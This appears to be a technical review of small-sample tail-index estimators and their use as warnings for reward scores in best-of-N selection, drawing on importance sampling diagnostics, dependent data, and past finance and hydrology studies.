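Under an exact power law, no unbiased estimate from seven tail values has a smaller standard deviation than the Hill estimate, whose standard deviation is 38% of ξ. A better estimator for 30 to 100 responses must therefore use values from further down the sample and correct the resulting bias, drop the assumption of a power law, or use outside information. Fedotenkov (2020) gives formulas for over a hundred candidates in *A Review of More Than One Hundred Pareto-Tail Index Estimators*.

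### Combining Hill estimates from many thresholds

Huisman, Koedijk and colleagues (2001), in *Tail-Index Estimates in Small Samples*, proposed a method for financial returns that doesn't depend on a single K. It uses the fact that the bias of the Hill estimate grows almost linearly with K in the upper part of a sample. One computes the estimate for every K from 1 to some limit m and fits the line

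ξ̂(K) = a + bK + error.

The intercept a is the new estimate, because the bias should vanish as K approaches zero. Hill estimates from small K are noisier, with a variance proportional to 1/K, so the fit weights each squared error by K. The new estimate is a weighted average of Hill estimates, with negative weights on those with the largest K.

Palm, Huisman and colleagues (2002) applied the method to about 900 weekly returns on each of 16 currencies in *The tail fatness of FX returns reconsidered*. For the German mark against the US dollar, they estimated a tail exponent of 5.3, with a standard error of 0.5. Earlier studies of somewhat different periods had found 3.2 and 3.4, which would mean much heavier tails. This comparison alone can't show which estimate is more accurate, because the true exponent is unknown. However, Huisman and colleagues report that their small-sample estimates were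 close to nearly unbiased estimates from extremely large datasets.

*Robust Properties of Stock Return Tails* (LeBaron, 2008) supports the regression method with a simulation in which the true ξ is known. In 1,000 samples of 20,000 values from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the method's root-mean-square error was 0.013, compared with 0.033 for the Hill estimate at its best K. The method was also much less sensitive to the choice of m than the Hill estimate was to the choice of K. It worked best with m at 21% of the sample and nearly as well over a wide range around that value.

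At N = 50 the advantage largely disappears. Palm and colleagues give N/2 as an example of a limit for m, which here means 25 thresholds. Under an exact power law, the intercept from 25 thresholds has a standard deviation of 43% of ξ, slightly worse than the plain Hill estimate from seven values. For the Fréchet distribution, where the bias is close to linear, the intercept's error is about 45%, compared with 39% for the Hill estimate at K = 7.

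The method works better on normal scores, where the intercept with m = 10 averages about 0.15, much closer to the true value of 0 than the Hill estimate's 0.39. But with only ten thresholds, the standard deviation under a power law rises to 68% of ξ. For scores centred on zero, m cannot be much larger because the threshold can become negative.

### Bias correction and trimming

Other corrections work on the log-spacings, Y_j = j·ln(X(j)/X(j+1)). The average of the first K log-spacings is the Hill estimate. Under an exact power law they all have mean ξ, while under the second-order condition their mean drifts:

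mean of Y_j ≈ ξ + b·(j/(K + 1))^(−ρ).

Fitting this curve separates ξ from the drift. *Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models* fixes ρ at −1 because estimating ρ from the same data adds too much noise. This makes the curve a straight line. In large samples, the corrected estimate has ((1 − ρ)/ρ)² times the variance of the Hill estimate. The factor is 4 for ρ = −1 and 9 for ρ = −0.5.

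The increase in standard deviation is even larger in small samples. With seven tail values and ρ fixed at −1, the standard deviation is 85% of ξ under an exact power law, compared with 38% for the Hill estimate. Reducing it to 38% takes about 30 tail values, more than half of a batch of 50.

Bladt, Albrecher and Beirlant (2019), in *Threshold selection and trimming in extremes*, keep the threshold X(K+1) but use only the b largest values above it:

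T = (average of the b largest log-ratios)/(1 + 1/(b + 1) + … + 1/K).

The denominator corrects for keeping only the largest ratios. With K = 14 and b = 7, the standard deviation is 27% of ξ, almost the same as for the Hill estimate from all 14 values. It is smaller than with K = 7 because the threshold is lower, which again introduces bias. Bladt and colleagues therefore use trimming mainly to choose K. If the tail above the threshold is close to a power law, T should hardly change with b.

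Trimming the largest values protects against outliers. With only the largest value removed, the estimate becomes the average of Y₂ to Y_K. For scores of 4.0, 3.6, 3.3 and 3.1 over a threshold of 3.0, the trimmed estimate is 0.16, close to the Hill estimate of 0.15. If the top score were 40 instead of 4.0, the Hill estimate would rise to 0.73 and the trimmed estimate would stay at 0.16. This is useful if the outlier is a recording error, but in best-of-N selection the top score belongs to the response the user will receive, so a warning that leaves it out is of little use.

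*Small sample estimation and testing for heavy tails* (Fabián, Stehlík and Střelec, 2011) describes the t-Hill estimator, which reduces the influence of the top score without removing it. It averages the ratios of threshold to score, takes the reciprocal and subtracts 1. With a top score of 40, it gives 0.44, which is between the other two estimates.

Some small-sample corrections only multiply the estimate by a constant. For the tail exponent, Fedotenkov lists a version that replaces K with K − 3 in the numerator to reduce the squared relative error. If K is the same for every prompt, such a correction doesn't affect Best-of-Tails, because it scales each κ and the median κ by the same factor.

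### Estimators that allow a negative index

The Hill estimate can't show whether a tail is heavy, because it is always positive. The moment estimator adds a second term to it. If m is the average of the K log-ratios and v is their variance, the estimate is

ξ̂ = m + ½(1 − m²/v).

For an exact power law, the log-ratios are exponential, so m² = v and the second term is zero. If the log-ratios vary less than exponential ones with the same mean, the second term is negative. It can then make the whole estimate negative, which indicates a finite endpoint.

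For the four scores above, the moment estimate is −0.57. It depends less than the Hill estimate on where the reward scale puts its zero, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 to the scores and threshold, or subtracting 2 from them, changes the Hill estimate greatly but leaves the moment estimate between −0.58 and −0.56. Its weakness is that v is usually too low in a small sample, which pushes the estimate down. *Generalized Sum Plots*, by Beirlant, Boniphace and Dierckx, works with the moment estimator and a generalised Hill estimator, and uses weighted regression to reduce the bias of the second.

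The Pickands estimator uses only three order statistics:

ξ̂ = ln[(X(k) − X(2k))/(X(2k) − X(4k))]/ln 2.

Shifting or stretching the scores does not change the Pickands estimate. With k = 2, the estimator compares the gap between the second- and fourth-highest scores with the gap between the fourth- and eighth-highest. Using so few scores makes it extremely noisy, with a standard deviation above 1 by the large-sample formula.

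### Generalised Pareto fits

One can also fit the generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses, the amounts by which scores exceed the threshold. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the ξ and σ that make the observed excesses most probable. With the four example scores there is no best fit, because the likelihood keeps rising as the fitted endpoint moves down towards the top score.

Probability-weighted moments avoid this failure. Let a₀ be the average excess. Let a₁ be the average after multiplying each excess by the share of the other excesses that are larger. The estimate is

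ξ̂ = 2 − a₀/(a₀ − 2a₁).

For the example, a₀ = 0.5 and a₁ = 0.125, so the estimate is exactly 0. This estimator can never give a value above 1, which excludes the heaviest tails in advance. The same four scores have produced estimates of 0.15, −0.57 and 0, which indicate a power law, a finite endpoint and an exponential tail, respectively.

A third option is a weak prior, a mild assumption about likely values that matters most when data are scarce, as hydrologists also use for floods. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, start from a method by Zhang and Stephens, which averages over plausible parameter values instead of taking the single most likely one. They then pull the result towards 0.5:

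adjusted ξ̂ = (K·ξ̂ + 10 × 0.5)/(K + 10).

The effect is similar to adding ten tail values from a distribution with ξ = 0.5. The table compares the estimators for seven tail values from a power law with ξ = 0.25. The last five rows rely on approximations for large K, so they are only rough guides.

| Estimator | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Hill | 0.09 |
| Regression over thresholds, m = 7 | 0.20 |
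| Bias correction with ρ = −1 | 0.21 |
| Moment | 0.39 |
| Generalised Pareto, likelihood | 0.47 |
| Generalised Pareto, probability-weighted moments | 0.48 |
| Generalised Pareto, likelihood with the pull towards 0.5 | 0.19, plus a bias of 0.15 |
| Pickands, k = 2 | 1.3 |

The Hill estimate has little scatter because it makes a strong assumption, that the tail is an exact power law measured from a known zero. The regression and the bias correction allow for a departure from the power law, which more than doubles the scatter. The moment, Pickands and unadjusted generalised Pareto estimates also allow a negative ξ, and their scatter is larger than ξ itself. The prior reduces the scatter of the likelihood fit by more than half, but it also makes prompts with different tails look more alike.

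### The k-hat diagnostic

The pull towards 0.5 comes from a widely used method in which a tail estimate does serve as a warning. Importance sampling estimates an average under a target distribution p from draws of another distribution g, which is easier to sample. Each draw θ gets the weight r = p(θ)/g(θ), and the estimate of the average of a quantity h is

(sum of r·h(θ))/(sum of r).

If g rarely produces values that are common under p, a few draws have very large weights and dominate the estimate. The extreme value index of the weights, which Vehtari and colleagues call k, measures this risk. The weights have a finite variance if k is below 0.5 and a finite mean if it is below 1.

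Pareto-smoothed importance sampling fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the M largest of S weights, where M is the smaller of S/5 and 3√S, rounded down. It replaces these weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, capped at the largest original weight. Users judge whether to trust the result from k̂ ("k-hat"), the estimate of the distribution's shape parameter k. The loo software package, which has more than three million downloads, uses the method to test statistical models.

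The result is suspect if k̂ exceeds the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(S). This cutoff comes from a rule of thumb that a reliable estimate needs at least 10^(1/(1−k)) draws, which is 100 for k = 0.5 and about 2,150 for k = 0.7. R Documentation's *pareto-k-diagnostic* notes that the earlier recommendation was two fixed thresholds, 0.5 and 0.7. The last column below shows how large the original estimate, before it is pulled towards 0.5, must be to trigger a warning.

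| Draws S | Tail values M | Cutoff for k̂ | Unadjusted estimate that triggers a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 4,000 | 189 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Below 100 draws, the cutoff is lower than the prior value of 0.5, so a sample with no information about the tail would trigger a warning. This is sensible when a missed alarm is worse than a false one. At S = 50, the large-sample formula for generalised Pareto fits implies a false alarm for about 15% of samples with k = 0 and a missed alarm for about 24% with k = 0.7. Best-of-Tails does not default to a warning when the sample is uninformative, and it uses an estimate from seven values without adjustment.

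### Evidence that k-hat predicts error

Vehtari and colleagues first ran 10,000 repetitions of a simulation with weights that had an exact power law. The number of draws needed for a fixed error closely followed the rule of thumb and quickly became impractically large above k = 0.7.

They also tested the diagnostic on real data. They fitted models of the levels of 105 proteins in 283 breast tumours, then used importance sampling to estimate, without refitting, how well each model would predict a tumour left out of the fit. For all cases with k̂ above 0.5, they refitted the model without the left-out tumour and compared the results. The stated margins of error were accurate for k̂ below 0.7 but not above it.

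In perhaps the most relevant test, the theoretical answer was misleading. The target was a normal distribution and g was a Student's t distribution with heavier tails, so the weights had an upper limit and their true index was negative. But as the number of dimensions rose from 1 to 1,024, 10,000 draws no longer came anywhere near that limit. k̂ rose past 0.7, and the estimates did become unreliable. By 128 dimensions, all but a few draws had weights of practically zero.

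k̂ was thus a poor estimate of the limiting index but a good guide to the error in the sample at hand. The same thing occurs with few draws. In an earlier version of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) compared three pairs of target and sampling distributions. With 100 draws, k̂ was 0.66, 0.66 and 0.64. With many more draws, the values became 0.66, 0.47 and −0.28. The 100 largest-to-smallest weights looked almost the same in all three cases, so a similar warning was appropriate even though the tails differed further out.

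This weakens one objection to tail estimates from small samples. An estimate can serve as a warning without matching the limiting ξ if the danger depends on the same part of the tail that the sample reveals. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge a constructed example in which a heavy tail looks thin in small samples, but they have seen this in their own work only with very small S.

### Why the link to error is firmer for weights

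In importance sampling, k̂ predicts the error of an estimate calculated from the weights themselves. If one weight is 10,000 times the typical weight, the estimate depends almost entirely on that draw, whatever made its weight large. The user can compute every weight up to a constant factor, which cancels. The weights also have a natural zero, so the user doesn't have to choose a maximum or a sigmoid first.

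Rewards have no such connection to the error in best-of-N selection. If the top score rises from 4 to 40 while the responses stay the same, best-of-N selection returns the same response, but the Hill estimate becomes almost five times as large. The error that matters depends on the response's true quality, which is not used to calculate the Hill estimate.

However, the weights e^(r/λ) in soft best-of-N selection are importance weights. A high k̂ for these weights would indicate that N responses are too few to approximate the method's target distribution well. It would not indicate a faulty reward model, because the target depends on the proxy rewards. *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting* (2020) draws the same distinction for statistical models. A k̂ below 0.7 indicates that the estimate of a model's predictive ability is reliable, but the predictive ability may still be poor.

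### The smallest samples tested

Few results exist for samples as small as a typical batch of responses. The next table gives the smallest sample sizes at which these studies report a usable comparison.

| Method | Study | Distribution | N | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression over thresholds | LeBaron | Student's t, three degrees of freedom | 20,000 | Error of 4% of ξ, against 10% for Hill |
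| t-Hill | Fabián and colleagues | Power law with a tenth of values from a heavier one | 1,000 | 62% too high at K = 100, against 93% for Hill |
| Bias correction with ρ = −1 | *Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference* | Student's t and Burr, a family with power-law tails | 500 | Lower mean squared error than Hill at moderate K in most cases with ρ above −1 |
| k̂ | Vehtari and colleagues | Weights from normal and Student's t distributions | 100 | 0.66, 0.66 and 0.64, where larger samples gave 0.66, 0.47 and −0.28 |

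Palm and colleagues also cite a test on simulated financial returns in which the regression method was nearly unbiased with 250 observations. Estimates from a nearly unbiased method can still vary widely between samples, and this variation is the larger problem for a single prompt.

Fabián and colleagues note that practical datasets often have fewer than 50 values, but they compare tail estimators on samples of about 1,000. They do use smaller samples for the simpler question of whether data are normal. With 25 values from a power law with a tail exponent of 10, the Shapiro–Wilk test rejected normality 96% of the time. But such a sample is almost exponential in shape, and the test detects its skew, so it would reject normality nearly as often for exponential scores, which have ξ = 0.

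With 30 to 100 responses, a prior is therefore the only one of these methods that greatly reduces the scatter of the estimates without requiring more tail values. The prior value of 0.5 and its weight of ten observations suit importance weights, but there is no reason to expect them to suit rewards. A prior for rewards would have to come from the scores of other prompts.

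## When the samples are not independent

All the margins of error so far assume independent scores, so that each of the K tail values adds new information. Ordinary best-of-N selection meets this condition because the language model writes each response separately, with the same prompt and settings, and the random choices behind one response don't affect the others. Hsu and colleagues assume independent responses in their theory and generated their responses this way, at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged.

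### Similar answers can be independent

Responses to the same prompt are often similar, which is easy to mistake for dependence. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 metaphors from each of 15 models on each of 12 topics, including time and love. Similarity was measured on a scale where 1 means practically the same meaning. It averaged 0.805 between responses from the same model to the same prompt, while the median between responses to different prompts was about 0.11. Of the 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% compared it to a river.

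These figures show what the models tend to write, but they don't show that one response influenced another. Two flips of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time usually agree even though they are independent. Much of the similarity also comes from answering the same request, since pairs of responses that expressed different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

Repetition violates another assumption behind the gamma law, that no two scores are equal, because a reward model normally gives identical texts identical scores. Exact copies can occur even in free-form writing, and an earlier study by Jiang and colleagues reported two models that returned identical text. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that matches are common when a prompt has only a few likely answers, as when people complete the phrase "as busy as a". A low temperature should also make copies more common.

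Suppose the highest-scoring answer to a prompt has a 20% chance of appearing on each draw. In 64% of batches of 32 independent responses, that answer appears at least six times. K is 5 at this sample size, so in these batches the threshold and all the tail values are equal, and κ is exactly zero. Best-of-Tails then uses α = 1, its least cautious setting. In the other 36% of batches, κ is positive and the method is more cautious, although the prompt is the same. Extreme value theory does not help here, because a distribution that puts 20% of its probability on its highest value has no tail shape to estimate.

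### How copies widen the error

Suppose K = 8 and the tail is four scores, each appearing twice. The Hill estimate averages eight log-ratios, but the second copy of each score adds no information, so the result equals the average of four. Its standard error is 50% of ξ, compared with 35% for eight independent scores. In general, if every tail value appears m times, the variance is m times as large as it would be with K independent scores.

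Some responses may have more copies than others. If the distinct tail values appear m₁, m₂, … times, and the number of copies is unrelated to the score, the effective number of tail values is

K²/(m₁² + m₂² + …).

This is the number of independent values that would give the same standard error under an exact power law.

| Copies of each distinct score, K = 8 | Effective number of tail values | Standard error, as a share of ξ |
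|---|---|---|
| No score repeated | 8 | 35% |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 2.3 | 66% |

The last two rows both have four distinct scores, but in the last row a single response largely determines the estimate.

Copies also cause bias when they straddle the threshold. If every score appears twice and K = 7, the tail contains three pairs and one copy of the fourth-highest distinct score. The other copy is the threshold, so the logarithm of their ratio is zero, and the estimate averages 86% of the true value. With K = 5, it averages 80%.

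In the earlier example with 16 responses and K = 4, rewards of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 over a threshold of 0.70 gave κ = 0.59. If the response with a reward of 0.80 appeared three times, the threshold would rise to 0.80 and κ would fall to 0.25. A second copy of the best response would raise κ slightly, to 0.64. A reward model that scores responses only in whole numbers from 1 to 10 causes the same ties even if all the responses differ.

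Deleting the copies would remove the ties, but it would also change what the estimate describes. A response that appears five times is one the model is likely to write, so best-of-N sampling is likely to draw it again. After deletion, it counts the same as a response the model rarely writes. Removing near-copies also requires a similarity threshold. Merging all responses with a similarity above 0.8 would combine many different ideas, since 20% to 32% of the different-idea pairs in the data of Schaeffer and colleagues exceeded that level. Textual similarity is also an imperfect guide to the scores, because a reward model may score two river metaphors quite differently.

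### Procedures that link the responses

Responses are dependent when the model conditions later ones on earlier ones. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) compares independent sampling with two methods that do this. In enumeration, the model writes a list of responses in one pass. In iterative sampling, the user repeatedly shows the model its list so far and asks for one more response. A model that avoids repeating itself produces fewer copies, which could reduce the chance error. But the tenth response then comes from a different distribution than the first, so no single ξ describes the batch.

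Revision usually has the opposite effect. If each draft starts from the previous one, a good passage or a flaw that the reward model scores too highly can persist through several drafts. Several of the highest scores may then be due to the same passage or flaw.

In tree search, responses are dependent because many share the same opening. Suppose that a model writes four openings and continues each in eight ways, giving 32 responses. Half of all possible openings never lead to a score above some high level, while each continuation of the other half has a one-in-four chance of exceeding it. On average, four of the 32 responses exceed the level, the same as if each had an independent one-in-eight chance. But the variance of that number is 7 instead of 3.5, because a batch may contain several good openings or none. Chiang, Kato and Sasaki (2024), in *Extremal Quantiles under Two-Way Clustering*,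 similarly divide the variance of extreme quantiles, for data such as sales by store and product, into a part from factors that many observations share and a part from the individual observations. Beam search departs further from independent sampling, because in its standard form it keeps the most probable partial responses at each step and involves no random draws.

Even independent responses can have dependent scores. Scaling each batch by its own lowest and highest score makes every scaled score depend on those two responses, and also makes κ infinite. An ordinary Hill estimate on the scaled scores then uses the lowest score as its zero point. For batches of 50 normal scores, the standard deviation of that zero point across batches is almost half that of the scores.

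### Clusters of extremes

Time-series statistics has a theory for such cases, because floods, storms and market losses often come in clusters. The usual measure of this clustering is the extremal index θ, a number between 0 and 1. Berghaus and Bücher (2016), in *Weak convergence of a pseudo maximum likelihood estimator for the extremal index*, describe it as the reciprocal of the expected cluster size. If extremes typically come in pairs, θ is 0.5. The extremal index is unrelated to the extreme value index ξ, despite the similar name.

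Drees (2002) explains in *Extreme Quantile Estimation for Dependent Data with Applications to Finance* that the maximum of N dependent values behaves like the maximum of θN independent ones, where θ is the extremal index. In best-of-N selection with θ = 0.5, the best of 64 responses would score about as high as the best of 32 independent ones.

For the Hill estimate, the extremal index is not enough. Drees (2007), in *Some aspects of extreme value statistics under serial dependence*, gives a formula for a series in which each value equals φ times the previous one plus an independent heavy-tailed shock. In large samples, the variance of the Hill estimate for the absolute values is

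(ξ²/K) · (1 + φ^(1/ξ))/(1 − φ^(1/ξ)), for φ between 0 and 1.

A chain of revisions may behave somewhat like such a series, where φ is the share of a score that carries over to the next draft. The table shows how many times larger the standard error is than it would be for independent values.

| φ | ξ = 0.25 | ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.29 |
| 0.8 | 1.55 | 2.13 |
| 0.9 | 2.19 | 3.09 |

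Heavier tails make the problem worse because a very large shock keeps several later values above the threshold. With φ = 0.8 and ξ = 0.5, an extreme value has a 64% chance of being followed by another. The average cluster has 2.8 values, but the estimate's variance is 4.6 times as large as under independence, because cluster sizes vary and large clusters increase the variance disproportionately, as in the example with five copies of one response. Seven tail values from this series contain about as much information as one and a half independent ones. For another class of series, Drees shows that even the full distribution of cluster sizes does not determine the variance.

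These formulas rely on results by Tailen Hsing and others from around 1990, which show that the Hill estimate still approaches a normal distribution if the dependence between samples fades quickly enough with distance. In *On Tail Index Estimation for Dependent, Heterogeneous Data* (2005), the economist Jonathan Hill extended this to a much broader class of series and showed how to estimate the variance without a model of the dependence. His variance estimate adds up products of pairs of tail terms, giving less weight to pairs further apart in time. His proof requires K to grow faster than √N, so it doesn't cover the rule used by Best-of-Tails. The method also needs samples with a time order, such as a chain of revisions, so it doesn't apply to a set of separate responses.

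A small K can partly protect the Hill estimate from dependence between samples. In the simulations in *The tail empirical process for some long memory sequences* (2010), the estimate behaved almost as it would with independent data when it used few extremes, but the effect of dependence dominated when it used many. "Few" is relative to the sample size, though, and seven values out of 50 are already 14% of the batch.

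Two remedies from time series analysis are hard to apply to responses. One is to keep only the highest value from each cluster, which Drees recommends when clusters are short and clearly separate, such as wave heights during individual storms. Exact copies of a response form such clusters, but near-copies and revised drafts do not. The other remedy is to model the dependence and estimate the tail from the model's residuals. In one of Drees's simulations with 2,000 values, the data departed slightly from the assumed model, and standard tests rarely detected the difference. This departure made the error in an extreme quantile more than seven times as large as when he ignored the model. With only a few dozen scores, a wrong model would be even harder to detect.

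### What financial returns showed

Share prices go through calm and turbulent periods, so large losses tend to occur close together, a pattern economists call volatility clustering. For years, economists nevertheless calculated the standard errors of their tail estimates as if returns were independent. Kearns and Pagan (1997), in *Estimating The Density Tail Index For Financial Time Series*, simulated returns with realistic dependence and concluded that these standard errors "greatly exaggerated" the precision of the estimates. They also reanalysed share returns and reached different conclusions about the likelihood of extreme values.

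Drees found the same problem in returns on the Nasdaq Composite index. His confidence intervals for extreme losses were much shorter when he assumed independence than when he allowed for dependence. In simulations, the wider intervals usually had coverage much closer to the stated level.

Iglesias and Linton (2009), in *Estimation of Tail Thickness Parameters from GJR-GARCH Models*, note that most financial applications still appeared to assume the simple formulas. They also write that dependence leaves the distribution of the Hill estimate unchanged in linear series, which conflicts with the formula given by Drees. They quote Kearns and Pagan's warning that good estimates are unlikely without a large sample because K can rise only slowly with N.

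Separate responses to a single prompt have no equivalent of a market's turbulent periods, so the financial evidence does not show that the standard errors of their tail-index estimates are too small. That evidence is more relevant to revision and tree search, where high scores can have a common origin.

### Overlap between test batches

Experiments can also introduce dependence between batches, not just within them. To save computation, Hsu and colleagues drew all the test batches for a prompt from one fixed pool, usually of 4,096 responses. Two batches of 50 from such a pool share fewer than one response on average, but two batches of 1,024 share about 256. The best response in the pool appears in nearly a quarter of the larger batches.

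At N = 1,024, ten trials on one prompt therefore provide less evidence than ten fresh batches. Averaging ten independent estimates of κ would reduce the standard error to 32% of a single estimate's, but with this much overlap it falls only to a little over half. The overlap has little effect on the published accuracy curves, because they average over hundreds of prompts with separate pools.

At small N, overlap is negligible, but a graph of ten-trial averages would make the warning look far more dependable than it is for any single user. The average describes how well a method works overall, but a user gets only one batch and one estimate. At N = 50, a prompt with a true κ of 1.25 times the pivot gets an α on the wrong side of 1.5 in 33% of batches. Averaging κ over ten independent batches first would reduce that error rate to 4%.

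*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of factual knowledge in language models, sampled eight responses per question and calculated the share of facts that a model got right more than half the time. This share was stable, staying within about half a percentage point across 1,000 resamplings. Results for individual questions are much less certain. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, four or fewer of its eight responses will be correct in 41% of cases, and the fact will miss the more-than-half threshold.

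The existing pools could show how much results vary between the batches that users draw. A pool of 4,096 responses divides into 81 separate batches of 50, each with its own κ, α and selected response. Comparing the 81 values of κ for one prompt would show the chance error directly, without assuming a power law. At N = 1,024, the same pool yields only four batches.

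## What short records taught finance and hydrology

Economists and hydrologists estimated tail indices from short records decades before Best-of-Tails applied one to reward scores. Economists argued for years over a conclusion that their samples could not support. Hydrologists, who cannot collect more flood years on demand, largely stopped relying on single records and began using information from other sites.

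### Do market returns follow stable laws?

A stable law is a distribution for which the sum of independent draws has the same distribution as one draw, apart from centre and scale. The normal distribution is the best-known example. Benoit Mandelbrot in 1963 and Eugene Fama in 1965 proposed other stable laws for market returns, since a month's price change is the sum of many smaller changes. Each stable law has a stable index between 0 and 2, with 2 giving the normal distribution. Below 2, the law has infinite variance and power-law tails whose tail exponent equals the stable index.

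A tail exponent above 2 (ξ below 0.5) would therefore rule out stable laws. Hill estimates for returns were often near 3, and a series of studies rejected stable laws on that evidence.

*Measuring Tail Thickness to Estimate the Stable Index Alpha* (McCulloch, 1997) showed that a tail-index estimate above 2 does not rule out a stable law, because samples from a stable law with an index as low as 1.65 can be expected to produce such estimates. *Levy-stable distributions revisited* (Weron, 2001) simulated this effect with samples of 10,000 values, equivalent to about 40 years of daily returns.

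| True tail exponent | Hill estimate of the exponent | True ξ | Estimated ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.67 |
| 1.8 | 2.8 to 2.9 | 0.56 | 0.34 to 0.36 |
| 1.95 | 4.4 to 4.6 | 0.51 | 0.22 to 0.23 |

For a true exponent of 1.8, the Hill plot levels off at about 2.85 between K = 200 and K = 400, which is where a user would read the estimate. With 300 tail values, the conventional 95% interval runs from about 2.5 to 3.2, so it excludes both the true exponent and every stable law.

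The error arises because a stable law with an index near 2 resembles a normal distribution except far from the centre. For a symmetric law of unit scale, the far tail is

P(X > x) ≈ C·x^(−a), where C = Γ(a)·sin(πa/2)/π.

Here a is the stable index and Γ is the gamma function. C is 0.20 when a is 1.5, 0.09 at 1.8, 0.02 at 1.95 and zero at 2. As C shrinks, the power law applies to a smaller share of the draws. The stretch between the normal-looking centre and the true tail falls off faster than the true tail and looks like a power law with a larger exponent.

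Larger samples help only if the user discards nearly all the values. For a true exponent of 1.8, Weron got good estimates from a million values only when K, the number of largest values used, was below about 400, or 0.04% of the sample. For a true exponent of 1.95, even with 100 million values, the estimate was below 2 only when K was under 20,000.

The bias for normal scores was in the other direction, making a light tail look heavy. Here it makes a heavy tail look lighter.

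Weron acknowledges that these simulations do not show that returns are stable. McCulloch fitted a stable law to stock returns and obtained an index of 1.845, but such a fit assumes that returns are stable, which is the point in dispute. DuMouchel (1983), in *Estimating the Stable Index α in Order to Measure Tail Thickness*, had already found that if the data are not stable, the fitted index does not reliably measure how fast the tail falls off.

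*On the scaling of the distribution of daily price fluctuations* (2011) applies the argument to the Mexican stock index, for which an earlier study had estimated exponents of 3.6 and 3.5 and rejected stable laws. In a simulated stable sample of 2,502 values with a true exponent of 1.7, the threshold rule of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman gave an estimate of 2.14. An estimate above 2 therefore does not rule out a stable law, but the simulation leaves most of the gap between 1.7 and 3.6 unexplained.

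### From a thousand returns to a million

Barunik and Vacha (2012), in *Monte Carlo-Based Tail Exponent Estimator*, examined how much data the Hill estimate needs under stable laws. They simulated 1,000 series for each of ten stable indices from 1.1 to 2, at lengths from 1,000 to 1,000,000 values. With 1,000 values, about four years of daily returns, they could hardly tell one index from another. Using at most the top 1% of 100,000 values, they still could not tell apart indices between 1.2 and 1.6. Under an exact power law, 1,000 tail values would leave a chance error of only about 3%, so much of the overlap between the estimates probably comes from bias and from using fewer tail values.

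Researchers concluded that the Hill estimate needs at least a million values. Even then, the right choice of K, the number of largest values used, depends on the tail index being estimated. For the estimate to fall within 5% of the true index, K had to be between 1,500 and 2,500 when the index was 1.5, but between 200 and 800 when it was 1.8.

At much larger K, the estimate crosses the true value again. Among values of K above 1% of the sample, Barunik and Vacha found that the best was about 20% of the sample for an index of 1.5 and about 22% for 1.8. With K this large, the threshold is close to zero, which inflates the log-ratios, and this error happens to cancel the other one. If the distribution had a different centre, the errors would cancel at a different K or not at all.

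Their own estimator uses this bias. For each index from 1.01 to 2 in steps of 0.01, it simulates many stable samples of the same length as the data and averages their Hill estimates at every K from 1% to 20% of the sample. The estimate is the index whose average curve is closest to the data's curve. With 1,000 values and a true index of 1.5, the middle 95% of estimates fell between 1.35 and 1.63. With a true index of 1.8, they fell between 1.62 and 1.89.

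The method estimated a stable index between 1.54 and 1.93 for each of six stock indices. It could not have given a value above 2, because its search stops there. It would also have assigned a stable index to returns drawn from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which have a finite variance. The narrow ranges are accurate only if returns follow a stable distribution.

Matching the data to simulations of the same size works for any assumed family of distributions. With 50 reward scores, it would at least account for the bias at that sample size, which large-sample formulas leave out.

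### Six threshold rules and 17,918 stocks

The choice of threshold matters as much in practice as in these simulations. In *Tail Index Estimation*, Danielsson, Ergun and de Vries (2024) compared six automatic rules for choosing it, including their own quantile rule. They first drew 10,000 samples of 10,000 values each from Student's t distributions, whose tail exponent equals the degrees of freedom.

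| Rule | Average estimate, true exponent 2 | Average estimate, true exponent 4 | Average estimate, true exponent 6 | Average K, true exponent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best K in theory | 1.92 | 3.59 | 4.95 | 78 |
| Danielsson and colleagues' quantile rule | 2.02 | 3.53 | 4.51 | 237 |
| Automated reading of the Hill plot | 1.99 | 3.48 | 4.29 | 52 |
| Top 5% of values | 1.85 | 2.87 | 3.38 | 500 |
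| Drees and Kaufmann | 1.70 | 2.63 | 3.13 | 755 |
| Version of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman | 1.60 | 2.17 | 2.40 | 1,314 |
| Double bootstrap | 2.76 | 6.18 | 9.32 | 54 |

The version of the Clauset rule used here kept far too many values, although the theoretical analysis that Belzile and Davison cite predicts that the rule will keep too few.

In samples of 10,000 values with a true exponent of 4, estimates from the top 5% of values averaged 2.87. Weron's stable samples of the same size, with a true exponent of 1.8, gave 2.85. An estimate near 2.9 from a sample of this size can therefore come from a distribution with infinite variance or from one with finite variance and a much lighter tail.

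Danielsson and colleagues then applied the rules to the daily returns of 17,918 US stocks, each with at least 48 months of data. The average absolute difference between two rules' estimates of a stock's tail exponent ranged from 0.19 to 6.11, depending on the pair. The largest differences arose because the double bootstrap sometimes chose very few values, but differences between the other rules still reached 1.09. A drop in the exponent from 4 to 3 is enough to imply that the fourth moment, which governs how precisely one can estimate the variance, is infinite. In an earlier version of the paper, Danielsson, Ergun and colleagues (2016) reported differences of 0.13 to 1.80 and noted that they fell outside the Hill estimate's confidence interval.

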